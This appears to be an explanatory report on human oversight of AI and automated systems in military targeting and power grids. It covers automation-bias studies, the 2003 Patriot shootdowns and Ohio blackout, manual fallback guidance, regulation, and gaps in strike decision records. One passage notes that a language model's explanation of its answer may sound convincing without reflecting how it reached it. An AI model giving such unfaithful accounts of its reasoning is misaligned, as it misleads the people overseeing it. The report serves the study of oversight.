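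Now suppose that all 50 errors come from outdated entries in a database, and that the reviewers check each nomination against the same database. The reviewer looks up the warehouse, finds the same outdated entry listing it as a fuel depot, and approves the nomination. As many as 50 wrong nominations can get through, though a reviewer might still catch some by noticing other evidence, such as washing lines on the roof.

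Most cases will fall between these extremes. If the reviewers' own source repeats a share c of the errors, and the reviewers catch none of those, 10 + 40c wrong nominations get through.

| Share of errors repeated in the reviewers' source | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 10 |
| Half | 20 | 30 |
| All | 0 | 50 |

Adding reviewers helps only in the first two rows. A second reviewer who also has fresh evidence and catches 80% of the errors that reach them would cut the remaining 10 to 2. A second reviewer with the same database would leave all 50 errors in place, even though the warehouse folder would then contain two signatures and the software's recommendation.

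A reviewer may be unable to tell which row of the table applies. Human Rights Watch lists reasons that include missing information about the data that went into a system, the interaction of its many components, and military or commercial secrecy.

People can also learn a machine's errors, so that their judgement is no longer independent of it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes three experiments, none of them military, in which people classified items with help from a biased AI. In the third, participants kept making the AI's mistakes after the researchers removed it, and extended its bias to ambiguous items. If analysts learn their job from a system's output, their second opinions may partly repeat the system's judgements.

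### Competence and the freedom to say no

Singh's standard is that the operator should know what information the system uses, roughly how it reaches a recommendation, and where it fails. A competent reviewer does not need to understand the code. She gives the example of a system that cannot tell a fighter carrying a weapon from a civilian carrying a shovel. An operator who knows about this weakness will check what the person is holding.

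Officers can be taught an AI system's weaknesses only after someone has discovered them. Human Rights Watch argues that armed forces are fielding AI faster than they can test it, and that test results from one conflict may not apply to another. If so, even a well-trained officer may not know when to doubt the system.

Legal judgement about a strike rests on technical detail. An officer can't properly weigh the harm from a blast without some idea of how reliable the estimate of the number of residents is. This is a problem for advocates who hope that AI will free people for the harder questions. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes an ideal in which staff leave technical detail to the software and spend more time on matters such as compliance with the law.

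The freedom to say no is harder to observe than the other conditions. An officer may have every right to reject a nomination and still find it unwise. Marijan points to institutions that reward speed as one reason. Wrongly rejecting a target may also carry more risk for the officer than wrongly approving one. If an officer rejects a real launcher and it fires that night, everyone in the headquarters will know by morning, whereas the error of approving the wrong building may never come to light. Under the published American procedure, a commander can also go ahead after the intelligence agencies have given an unfavourable opinion, so a reviewer's objection may not prevent the strike.

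Rejection rates would be useful evidence here. In the example above, reviewers who catch 80% of the errors must reject at least 40 of 1,000 nominations, or 4%. If the actual rate were close to zero, either the software would be extraordinarily accurate or the reviewers would be missing most of its errors. An army could publish this rate without revealing anything about an individual strike, though a high rate would not prove that the reviewers had rejected the right nominations.

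### Experiments on people who take advice from machines

Critics usually attribute the danger to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence or to stop looking for it. People can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice when they have good reason to trust it. Researchers have found both, depending on whom they tested and how.

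*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight grey images for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for either an enemy or a civilian ally. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot said that it could make mistakes. Its opinions were in fact random, and it disagreed with the participant half the time.

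The first experiment had 135 participants, and the second, which ran online, had 423.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed the answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision to fire or hold fire when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct final answers when it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

People's first answers were right about two-thirds of the time, but they changed most of the answers the robot disagreed with, even though it was guessing. How human the robot seemed made little difference. In the second experiment, people still switched in 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box. Those who switched had been less sure of their first answer than those who kept theirs.

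But the conditions made deference likely. Participants never learned which answers were correct, so they could discover that the robot was useless only by noticing how often it disagreed with them. Their average confidence in their first answers was about 55%, and asking for a second opinion is reasonable when you are that unsure. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures, and they call for studies of people with relevant expertise. Real analysts can consult files and colleagues, and they usually have more than a few seconds to decide. The experiments are good evidence that uncertain people defer to a confident machine, but not of how often targeting staff do so.

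Skill and knowledge seem to make a difference. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Each had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using features such as wing tip shape. They could then change their answer after receiving advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

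Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. With AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The differences are modest, and switching isn't always an error, because some of the advice was correct. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice rounds without time pressure, barely better than chance, so many had little reason to prefer their own answer.

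In May 2025 researchers gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. The cadets changed their answers in 14% of rounds and the civilians in 23%. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice, the civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials. The number of trials suggests that the total used to calculate the 9% includes trials in which the AI was right. If so, the civilians followed closer to 18% of the wrong advice. The cadets were less than half as likely to make this error, according to Defense One (2026).

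Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain the gap, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They scored 77% in the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the civilians, and people who know the answer need advice less. The two groups also took the test three years apart.

Kahn and colleagues also found that the cadets switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one still in testing, with no significant difference between human and AI advisers. They read this as well-judged trust. But they had assigned correct and incorrect advice at random, so the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. It is sensible for an officer to trust tested systems more than untested ones, but the officer then depends on whoever vouches for the testing.

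*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, studied the participants closest to real targeting staff. In two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a detailed replica of a real targeting system. The abstract, reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong algorithm aversion and no sign of the feared automation bias. The aversion was greatest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and features that explained the AI's recommendation reduced it. A co-author of what appears to be the same study wrote for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. The co-author also complained that people often assert automation bias in targeting without any evidence.

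That complaint is fair. The Israeli study is serious evidence that soldiers don't simply follow the machine's recommendations. Its findings are hard to reconcile with the officers' accounts of Lavender, although Kahn and colleagues think early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong. Participants in an experiment are also not fighting a war and presumably have no superior demanding more targets.

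Reviewers can be reluctant to approve nominations without being good at spotting errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, and wary reviewers reject 30% of the total without being able to tell which are wrong. They would stop 15 errors along with 285 correct nominations, and 35 errors would still get through. To show that review works, an experiment would have to measure whether officers reject wrong nominations more often than correct ones. Likewise, explanations that make officers less averse to the AI are an improvement only if they help officers tell its good recommendations from its bad ones.

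Advice can also sway the moral judgement that lawyers want to reserve for people. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked for three months with an adviser in a simulated command centre, 41 with a robot and 21 with a human. They then used a five-point scale to choose how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 49% of the cadets with a robot adviser and 48% of those with a human adviser changed their choice. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their choice changed it again.

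The robot was about as persuasive as the person. Some cadets may have changed their minds because they were asked again, since the study had no comparison group that answered repeatedly without advice. The scenario, with millions of deaths, is also very different from a decision about one warehouse. But a cadet who shifts one way and then back in one sitting does not have a very firm view of what is proportionate, whether the advice comes from a robot or a person.

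More accurate software may not reduce the number of wrong targets that reviewers approve. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. They stop checking because checking rarely turns up an error. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that engineers cut the share of wrong nominations from 5% to 2%, but reviewers relax and catch 40% of the errors instead of 80%. Out of 1,000 nominations, they would then approve 12 wrong ones, compared with 10 before. An army can lose the benefit of a better system this way if it measures the software's accuracy but not how many errors its reviewers catch.

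### Human error and AI as a second check

People also make targeting mistakes without the software, so removing it would not necessarily improve their decisions. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger officer, describes a mistake he made in August 2009. His platoon was 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, and radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

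Ramos's case had what approval is supposed to secure, including a named person who accepted responsibility, but the decision was still wrong. He had three sources that agreed, and no AI was involved. Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still opposes letting a machine decide in close combat, because soldiers there must infer people's intentions from confusing scenes.

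People have also made mistakes by ignoring correct information from a machine. In 1988, the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. A fair test of AI in targeting would therefore compare people using it with people working without it under the same pressure.

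A War on the Rocks article proposes using AI to challenge target nominations as well as to produce them. A second system would act as a "red team", a group assigned to challenge its own side's plans, and would test each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. It could also remind a commander of earlier cases or of an ally's objections. The article predicts that commanders will welcome this because their careers, and perhaps their freedom, depend on making the right decision.

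A checking system could help staff make much better use of their 240 hours. Suppose it flags 40 of the 50 wrong nominations and, mistakenly, 95 of the 950 correct ones. Staff could then spend an hour on each of the 135 flagged targets and about seven minutes on each of the rest, instead of 14.4 minutes on every target. But ten wrong nominations would be among those that get seven minutes, and reviewers may be less watchful with these because the second system did not flag them. If the checking system uses the same outdated database as the first, it may not flag the warehouse at all. War on the Rocks itself warns that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time that the machine saved.

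A simpler measure, suggested by Holbrook and colleagues, is to make people think for a set period before they see the AI's recommendation, or to show it only when they ask. An officer would then have to form a view of the warehouse from the images and reports before learning that the software had called it a fuel depot. In a study of healthy meal planning, such methods reduced overtrust in AI. In targeting, they would take up some of the time that commanders bought the software to save.

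## Overriding a running system in air defence and critical infrastructure

When a system acts unless someone stops it, a supervisor cannot prevent an action just by withholding approval. They must intervene before a deadline that depends on the speed of a missile or machine. People missed that deadline in two cases from 2003, the American Patriot missile's attacks on allied aircraft and the North American blackout. Both systems ran on conventional software, but their supervisors had much the same job as people who now supervise AI.

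### The steps of an override

To override a running system, a person has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide whether to intervene, and act. The action then has to take effect. If these five steps take times t₁ to t₅, and T is the time from the start of the fault to the harm, the override works only if

t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄ + t₅ < T

T starts running when the fault occurs, even if nobody has noticed it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an air-defence system mistakes an airliner for a missile and will fire in 60 seconds. The operator takes 20 seconds to notice that the track looks odd, 25 to check with another unit, 5 to decide and 2 to press the stop button, and the system takes 1 second to respond. The total is 53 seconds, so the airliner survives. If the other unit answers 10 seconds later, the total is 63 seconds and the system has already fired. A better stop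 button could have saved at most 3 seconds. Noticing and checking take most of the time, and they depend on training, displays and communications.

Stopping the system can also get people killed if the track really is a missile, so a crew can't do it every time they have doubts.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot crews can approve each shot or, in automatic mode, let the system fire unless they stop it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces this mode to Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley is a psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with Patriot, including work for the US Army Research Laboratory. Patriot works lower than Safeguard, in crowded airspace where mistakes are much more likely, and the Army originally told units not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because intercepting a ballistic missile leaves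 too little time for a person to control each step. After the war, the Army came to rely on the automatic mode while cutting crews' training and experience.

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the battery's computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight path and other features, including the lack of a reply to an electronic "friend or foe" query. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions, were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria when it began its descent.

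The crew's screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification query and got no answer. The aircraft's transponder had most likely lost power, a fault that the cockpit might not have displayed. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted identification system, but the battery did not have its codes loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They had about one minute to decide. They fired, and their missile killed both airmen in the aircraft.

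Everything on the crew's screen supported the wrong classification, and they lacked the sources that might have contradicted it. Yet the inquiry thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. They would then not have needed to understand the error. But their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave little attention to recognising false alarms. Waiting would also have been risky, because a real anti-radiation missile could have killed them.

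According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew launched the missile themselves, so a human was in the loop. Hawley still attributes the shootdown to the Army's faith in automation. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, described Patriot's operating protocol in the war as "largely automatic". Relying on the computer's output to approve a shot within a minute is not very different from failing to stop an automatic one.

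US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had complied with the rules of engagement but counted those rules among the causes of the accident.

According to Hawley, commanders then tried to add a safeguard. They left the system in automatic mode but had units put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for the nonexistent missile but found a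 US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports a different finding from the military's published summary, which stated that two batteries had mistaken the jet itself for an incoming missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures. The summary gave no further detail. Central Command took more than 20 months to release it, according to a 2004 news article preserved in the AI Incident Database.

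If Hawley's account is right, the safeguard turned an order to get ready into an approval to fire, and the director who gave the order either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. Operators can abort a Patriot missile in flight, and an Army board decided that the evidence available at the time justified doing so. It recommended a formal reprimand. Hawley calls this hindsight and thinks the reprimand was unwarranted, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. To abort the missile, the director would have had to realise that his order had launched it, come to doubt the track, and act before the missile arrived. Hawley does not say how many seconds the director had, so it is hard to judge whether he had a real chance to abort.

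### Rare errors and what the Army changed

Patriot did its main job well in the same war. The Defense Science Board found that it engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. The two aircraft lost to Patriot amounted to one per 20,500 of the coalition's some 41,000 sorties, but 18% of the system's 11 engagements. The rates differ so much because friendly flights far outnumbered missiles, the same problem as in the hypothetical search for fighters among a million adults.

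The board blamed the friend-or-foe system, which had already performed poorly in many exercises. It also blamed the isolation of the batteries and a protocol better suited to heavy missile attacks, and it recommended giving operators more control.

The quickest change came after the F/A-18 shootdown, when the Air Force began requiring Patriot crews to get its approval for every shot, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but Hawley points out that there is often no time to get approval when a ballistic missile is incoming. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the restriction was never tested against one. It was still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

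The Army also revised its training. In a briefing reported by Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), it acknowledged that crews had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of their aircraft-tracking skills had weakened. Trainees now practise incidents like those of 2003 and learn to question the computer's classifications. But according to Hawley, the training did not get much longer, and crew members still moved on before they had mastered the job. Similar errors recurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

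The British commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended testing every aircraft's identification system after take-off and making the cockpit warning cover every kind of failure. These measures would give the aircrew a chance to notice a fault before a Patriot crew has to interpret it.

Hawley doubts that training alone can make people good supervisors, because they have to stay alert through long uneventful periods and then rebuild their understanding of the situation in seconds. A general who asked for his help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley still accepts automatic fire, because operators who insist on checking each missile may be overwhelmed when many arrive at once. He wants crews to use hard cases to learn when the system deserves trust, which is more demanding than telling them to trust or doubt it.

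### The blackout of August 2003

Power grid operators usually have more time to react than crews facing a missile, but that time can run out before they notice a problem. On 14 August 2003, a failure that began in Ohio cut off electricity to 50 million people in eight American states and Canada. The Register (2004) reported that the official investigation listed the silent failure of an alarm system at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, as one of the direct causes.

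FirstEnergy's operators could not watch every reading on their network, so they relied on alarms to alert them to important changes. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* describes the sequence of events that afternoon.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives, and the alarm software then stalls |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility phones about a line that briefly disconnected |
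| 14:41 | The main server running the alarms fails |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails |
| 15:05 | A major line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:08 | Technicians restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen |
| 15:32 | A second major line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:41 | A third does the same |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the technicians that the alarms are not working |

The rest of the control system generally kept collecting valid data, and the operators could still control the network. They could have checked the readings by hand if they had known that the alarms had failed, though some screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds at times took as long as 59. But the system had no alarm for such a failure, and the pens on the paper charts kept drawing, repeating the last valid reading as a flat line.

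Eighty-eight minutes passed between the last alarm and the operator's report. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), from the industry's reliability council, says that more than 90 minutes passed before operators began to suspect the failure. On either figure, noticing the failure took longer than the whole override should have, since industry rules gave operators at most 30 minutes to return an insecure network to a reliable state. The loss of a line at 15:05 made the network insecure, so operators had until 15:35 to restore it. At 15:35 the control room was still unaware of the problem.

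Unlike the Patriot crew, these operators had independent information. Neighbouring utilities, the regional coordinator and a nuclear plant phoned to report trouble, but the operators discounted the reports because their screens showed nothing wrong. When one neighbouring utility called about a line at 14:32, FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant. The technicians knew that the servers had failed but did not tell the control room.

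A working alarm might not have prevented the blackout. The Task Force simulated the network as it stood after the first line failed. For two of the further failures it considered, operators could not have made the network secure again within 30 minutes. They had the authority to disconnect some customers to keep power on for the rest, but they would have had to be ready to do it quickly. FirstEnergy had also let trees grow too close to its lines, and the first line to fail was carrying only 44% of its rated load.

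Once the technicians learned of the problem, they discussed a complete restart with the operators. They decided against it because the network was already precarious and the operators would have had even fewer working tools during the restart. Falling back to a simpler way of working can itself go wrong, and rehearsing it before an emergency is safer than working it out during one.

### Manual fallback when AI runs the equipment

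Utilities and factories are adding AI to operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and generators. The main joint guidance on this is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand.

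The guidance advises operators to build in ways to return any process that uses AI to conventional automation or manual control. It recommends setting thresholds for switching back, for instance when the AI's performance drops below a safe level, and including ways to bypass or replace the AI in emergency plans. It also recommends limiting the AI's direct control of equipment without a human in the loop. The agencies are especially wary of AI that changes settings itself, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments.

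The guidance states that it imposes no requirements and that any action under it is voluntary. An operator that installs AI with no manual fallback would be ignoring the agencies' advice but would not be breaking any of its rules.

Much of CISA's advice would have helped in Ohio. It recommends logging and monitoring the AI's inputs and outputs, and training staff to check its output against other sensors or their own senses. Automatic thresholds are particularly useful because they don't depend on an operator noticing the fault. But a threshold that relies on the stalled software will fail with it, so the check has to run separately.

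The guidance also warns that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. Suppose an AI monitor checks a generator once a minute and wrongly reports a fault in 0.5% of checks. It will raise about seven false alarms a day. If a real fault occurs once every ten days, staff will deal with about 72 false alarms for each real one, and they may have stopped responding quickly by the time the real one comes. CISA therefore tells operators to compare false alarms with the rate of real faults, rather than look at the error rate alone.

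Manual fallback also requires people who can still do the work. The guidance warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. Patriot crews lost their skill at tracking aircraft in this way. Sometimes there is no manual method. Engineers can go back to inspecting a generator on a fixed schedule, but no crew can guide an interceptor to a ballistic missile by hand, so switching off the automation may mean doing without the defence.

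### Which rules apply

No single set of rules covers all these systems, and the most detailed advice on fallback is the voluntary kind.

| Rule | What it covers | What it leaves out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons | Software that only recommends targets | Department policy, with an update ordered in June 2026 |
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI, including some infrastructure systems | Military use | Law, but the high-risk duties for these systems start in December 2027 |
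| CISA guidance | AI in industrial control | Weapons and targeting | Voluntary |
| Planned UN instrument | Lethal autonomous weapons | AI decision support that leaves the attack to a person | Not yet written |

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, applies to systems like Patriot, but Hawley's experience suggests that such policies can be too vague to make much difference. For about 20 years, he writes, air-defence systems had to operate under "positive human control", a term nobody clearly defined. Officials claimed to meet the requirement with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

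The EU AI Act requires human oversight and logging for high-risk infrastructure systems, but the EU has postponed these duties to December 2027. The logs can help operators spot a fault and can serve as evidence after an accident. The Act does not apply to military systems. A European power company could therefore have a legal duty to oversee its grid software, while an army using similar software to choose targets would have no such duty under the Act. The army would still have to obey the law of armed conflict.

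States have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the parties gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, which the UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude by the end of 2026.

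*UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that nearly 100 states wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations, but that vote could not override objections in Geneva. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument remained possible. Human Rights Watch complained that governments were putting off the problem while the technology advanced.

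The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Patriot's automatic mode is meant for missiles, so the treaty would probably restrict it rather than ban it. The 2003 shootdowns suggest that the restrictions would need to cover when crews may use the mode and how many friendly aircraft may be in the air, as well as whether someone is at the controls.

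## Why the record of an AI-assisted decision is hard to reconstruct

The investigators of the 2003 accidents could work out what information the operators had. They knew which symbol the Patriot crew saw before firing at the Tornado and the minute when FirstEnergy's alarm servers failed. Someone investigating an AI-assisted strike may not be able to work out what its operators were shown.

### What a full decision record contains

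Suppose the warehouse strike killed the families sheltering inside. An investigator would need six things to reconstruct the decision, and an army can lose any of them even when no one is trying to hide anything.

| Item | What it would tell her | How it goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Input data as they stood that day | Whether the database listed the warehouse as a fuel depot | Staff correct or overwrite the entry |
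| Model and software version | Which system nominated the building | The supplier replaces the model |
| Thresholds and prompts | How sure the software had to be, and what the analyst asked it | Staff change the settings without noting the old ones |
| Output shown | Whether the screen gave a confidence score or expressed any doubt | The system redraws the screen from current data and never saves the original |
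| What the approver opened, and for how long | Whether the officer looked at the images | The system logs only the final click |
| Legal and civilian-harm assessments | How many residents staff expected and what the lawyer advised | Advisers speak instead of writing, or file their work in another system |

Correcting the database after a mistake is right, but it destroys evidence unless the database keeps the old entry. To prevent this, engineers can store with every entry both when the fact was true and when someone recorded it. An investigator can then find out what the database contained at 6 a.m. on the day of the strike. Live video and intercepted calls take up far more space, so an army would probably save the few images behind each nomination and delete the rest.

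An investigator who knows which version of a model was used can't rerun it if the supplier has deleted it. She would have to run the images through its replacement, which may not make the same mistake. Even if the old model is still available, a changed setting can mislead her. Suppose the model reported a truck at the warehouse with a confidence score of 0.62, when the threshold for reporting an object was 0.60. If staff have since raised the threshold to 0.70, the same model run on the same images will not report the truck.

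Language models add another difficulty because they usually choose each word partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. Suppose a model that summarises the warehouse file leaves out the word "possibly" in 30% of runs. An investigator who repeats the request five times has a 17% chance of seeing the word every time, and she might wrongly conclude that the analyst's summary included it. A few hundred runs would let her estimate the 30% quite well, but no number of runs can show which summary the analyst read, so the system has to save the text when it displays it.

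Evidence of what the approver did is indirect. A log might show that the officer had the target folder open for four minutes, but not whether he read it. A commander who approved a whole list of targets after an oral briefing may never have opened the folders.

Even complete logs may be split among several organizations. In a system such as Maven, one company supplies the display, another may supply the language model, and intelligence agencies keep the source files. Each may use its own clock and delete its logs on its own schedule. If the display's clock runs a minute ahead of the model's, and forty analysts sent requests in that minute, an investigator can't match a question with its answer unless both logs carry the same request number. The investigator's access to a supplier's logs also depends on the contract.

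Secrecy can keep even a complete record from everyone outside the chain of command. In February 2026 the DoD Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, issued an advisory on standardising targeting terminology. The public can read its title but not its text, because it contains classified information and no redacted version exists.

### From "possibly" to a point on a map

A record can also be complete but misleading, because doubts tend to get lost when information passes from one agency to another. An analyst writes of the warehouse, "Possibly used for fuel storage, last confirmed in 2023." A second agency's database accepts only a fixed list of building functions, which includes "fuel storage" but not "possibly fuel storage," so a clerk enters "fuel storage." The targeting software imports only that category and the coordinates. Nobody has broken a rule, but the warehouse now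 appears on a map without the analyst's "possibly" or the 2023 date.

Suppose a hundred buildings went through this process and "possibly" meant a 40% chance. On average, sixty of the points would be wrong, and they would look exactly like points based on firm evidence. To find out that a point was uncertain, an officer would have to trace it back to the original note, which requires a stored link to that note and clearance to read the first agency's files. An analyst's note reportedly got lost before the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026.

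Common wording would help, but the Pentagon has only partly adopted it. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found in May that the Joint Staff, which works for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had added standard terms for levels of confidence to its doctrine, which is only advisory. The Joint Staff had not standardised how confident commanders must be to claim positive identification, meaning that a target is what they believe it to be. It objected that it had been asked only to standardise the terms. It may be right, but an investigator who reads "positively identified" in a strike file still can't tell how sure anyone was.

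### No record, or a record without reasons

The investigator can't reconstruct the decision if nobody kept the data. Even if she has every item in the table, replays the decision and gets the same nomination, she may still not know why the model put the warehouse on the list. A modern detection model may compute its score from millions of numerical settings, none of which corresponds to a reason that a person could read.

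Asking a language model to explain its answer does not solve this problem, because the explanation is also generated text and may sound convincing without describing how the model arrived at the answer.

Good records make the lack of reasons less serious because they allow experiments. The investigator can remove the outdated database entry from the saved inputs and run the same model again. If the warehouse drops off the list, the model would not have nominated it without that entry. With a language model, she has to compare rates across many runs. It might call the building a fuel depot in 90 of 100 runs with the entry and in 15 of 100 without it. She can learn which inputs mattered without understanding the model's inner workings, but only if someone saved the inputs and the old version of the model.

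To judge whether a commander acted lawfully, an investigator needs the output he saw and the files he could have opened more than the missing reasons behind the model's score. She needs those reasons to judge the people who built and tested the model, and to prevent the next mistake.

### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

American forces killed Al-Rawi, a student, by mistake in February 2024, on the night they struck more than 85 targets after a drone attack on an American base in Jordan. One strike hit a parked car in the Iraqi city of Al-Qaim while he was standing a few metres away. His brother Anmar, a nurse, told Airwars that he had to identify the remains and it took the family two days to gather them.

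Airwars counts up to three civilians reported killed in the strikes on that part of the city, along with three to five medical staff of the Popular Mobilisation Forces, an Iraqi force backed by Iran. American forces claimed a secondary explosion had caused some of the damage. Most sources said al-Rawi did not belong to any armed group, but Airwars records that one listed him among a brigade's "martyrs".

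That month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg, "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats." Central Command's later replies to Airwars and The Independent seem to conflict. Its spokesperson cited a comprehensive internal investigation and denied there was any indication of AI use, but then said the command had no way of knowing whether this strike was one of the 85.

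Both replies can be true. If a strike file has no place to record the use of AI, a search of the file will find no sign of it, even if someone used it. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the US military's civilian-harm assessments and reports that they have not so far examined the technology used to choose targets. The internal investigators may therefore never have checked whether AI was used.

The case does not show that AI caused al-Rawi's death. Moore spoke of finding possible threats, and analysts may have picked this target from other intelligence. The spokesperson's "no way of knowing" does not establish that no records exist, since Maven's logs might contain the answer and the spokesperson may not have had access to them. Still, Central Command's first reply was more reassuring than its knowledge justified. A list of the 85 targets that recorded how staff found each one would have shown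 whether AI was used to find this one.

The official account of who died is also unclear. According to Airwars' incident file, the American-led coalition admitted two civilian deaths in a quarterly report released on 31 December 2024. The report did not make clear whether they happened in Al-Qaim or in Syria on the same day. According to a later Airwars article, the Pentagon admitted one civilian casualty in a review released in the summer of 2025.

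The family received a letter of condolence, dated 29 January 2025, that did not describe the strike or explain whether anyone would be held accountable for it. Anmar al-Rawi said the US military had paid no compensation, and the spokesperson declined to comment on this. The Iraqi Red Crescent offered 250,000 dinars, about £141, towards repairing the family's house.

### The inspector general's review

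The Pentagon's Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan of August 2022 would have filled some of these gaps. It set 11 objectives, divided into 133 actions, due by the end of September 2025. The plan included training to prevent misidentification, standard procedures for investigating civilian harm, and a single data platform for all commands. The inspector general reported on 13 May 2026 that the department had mostly completed six or seven of the objectives by February 2025 (the report gives both counts) but had fully completed none by the deadline.

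In February 2025, the acting policy chief and the secretary of the Army each proposed abolishing or sharply reducing parts of the programme, after which progress stopped. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026. In the meantime, commands lost or reassigned their specialists, the steering committee stopped meeting, and the Army stopped funding the data platform.

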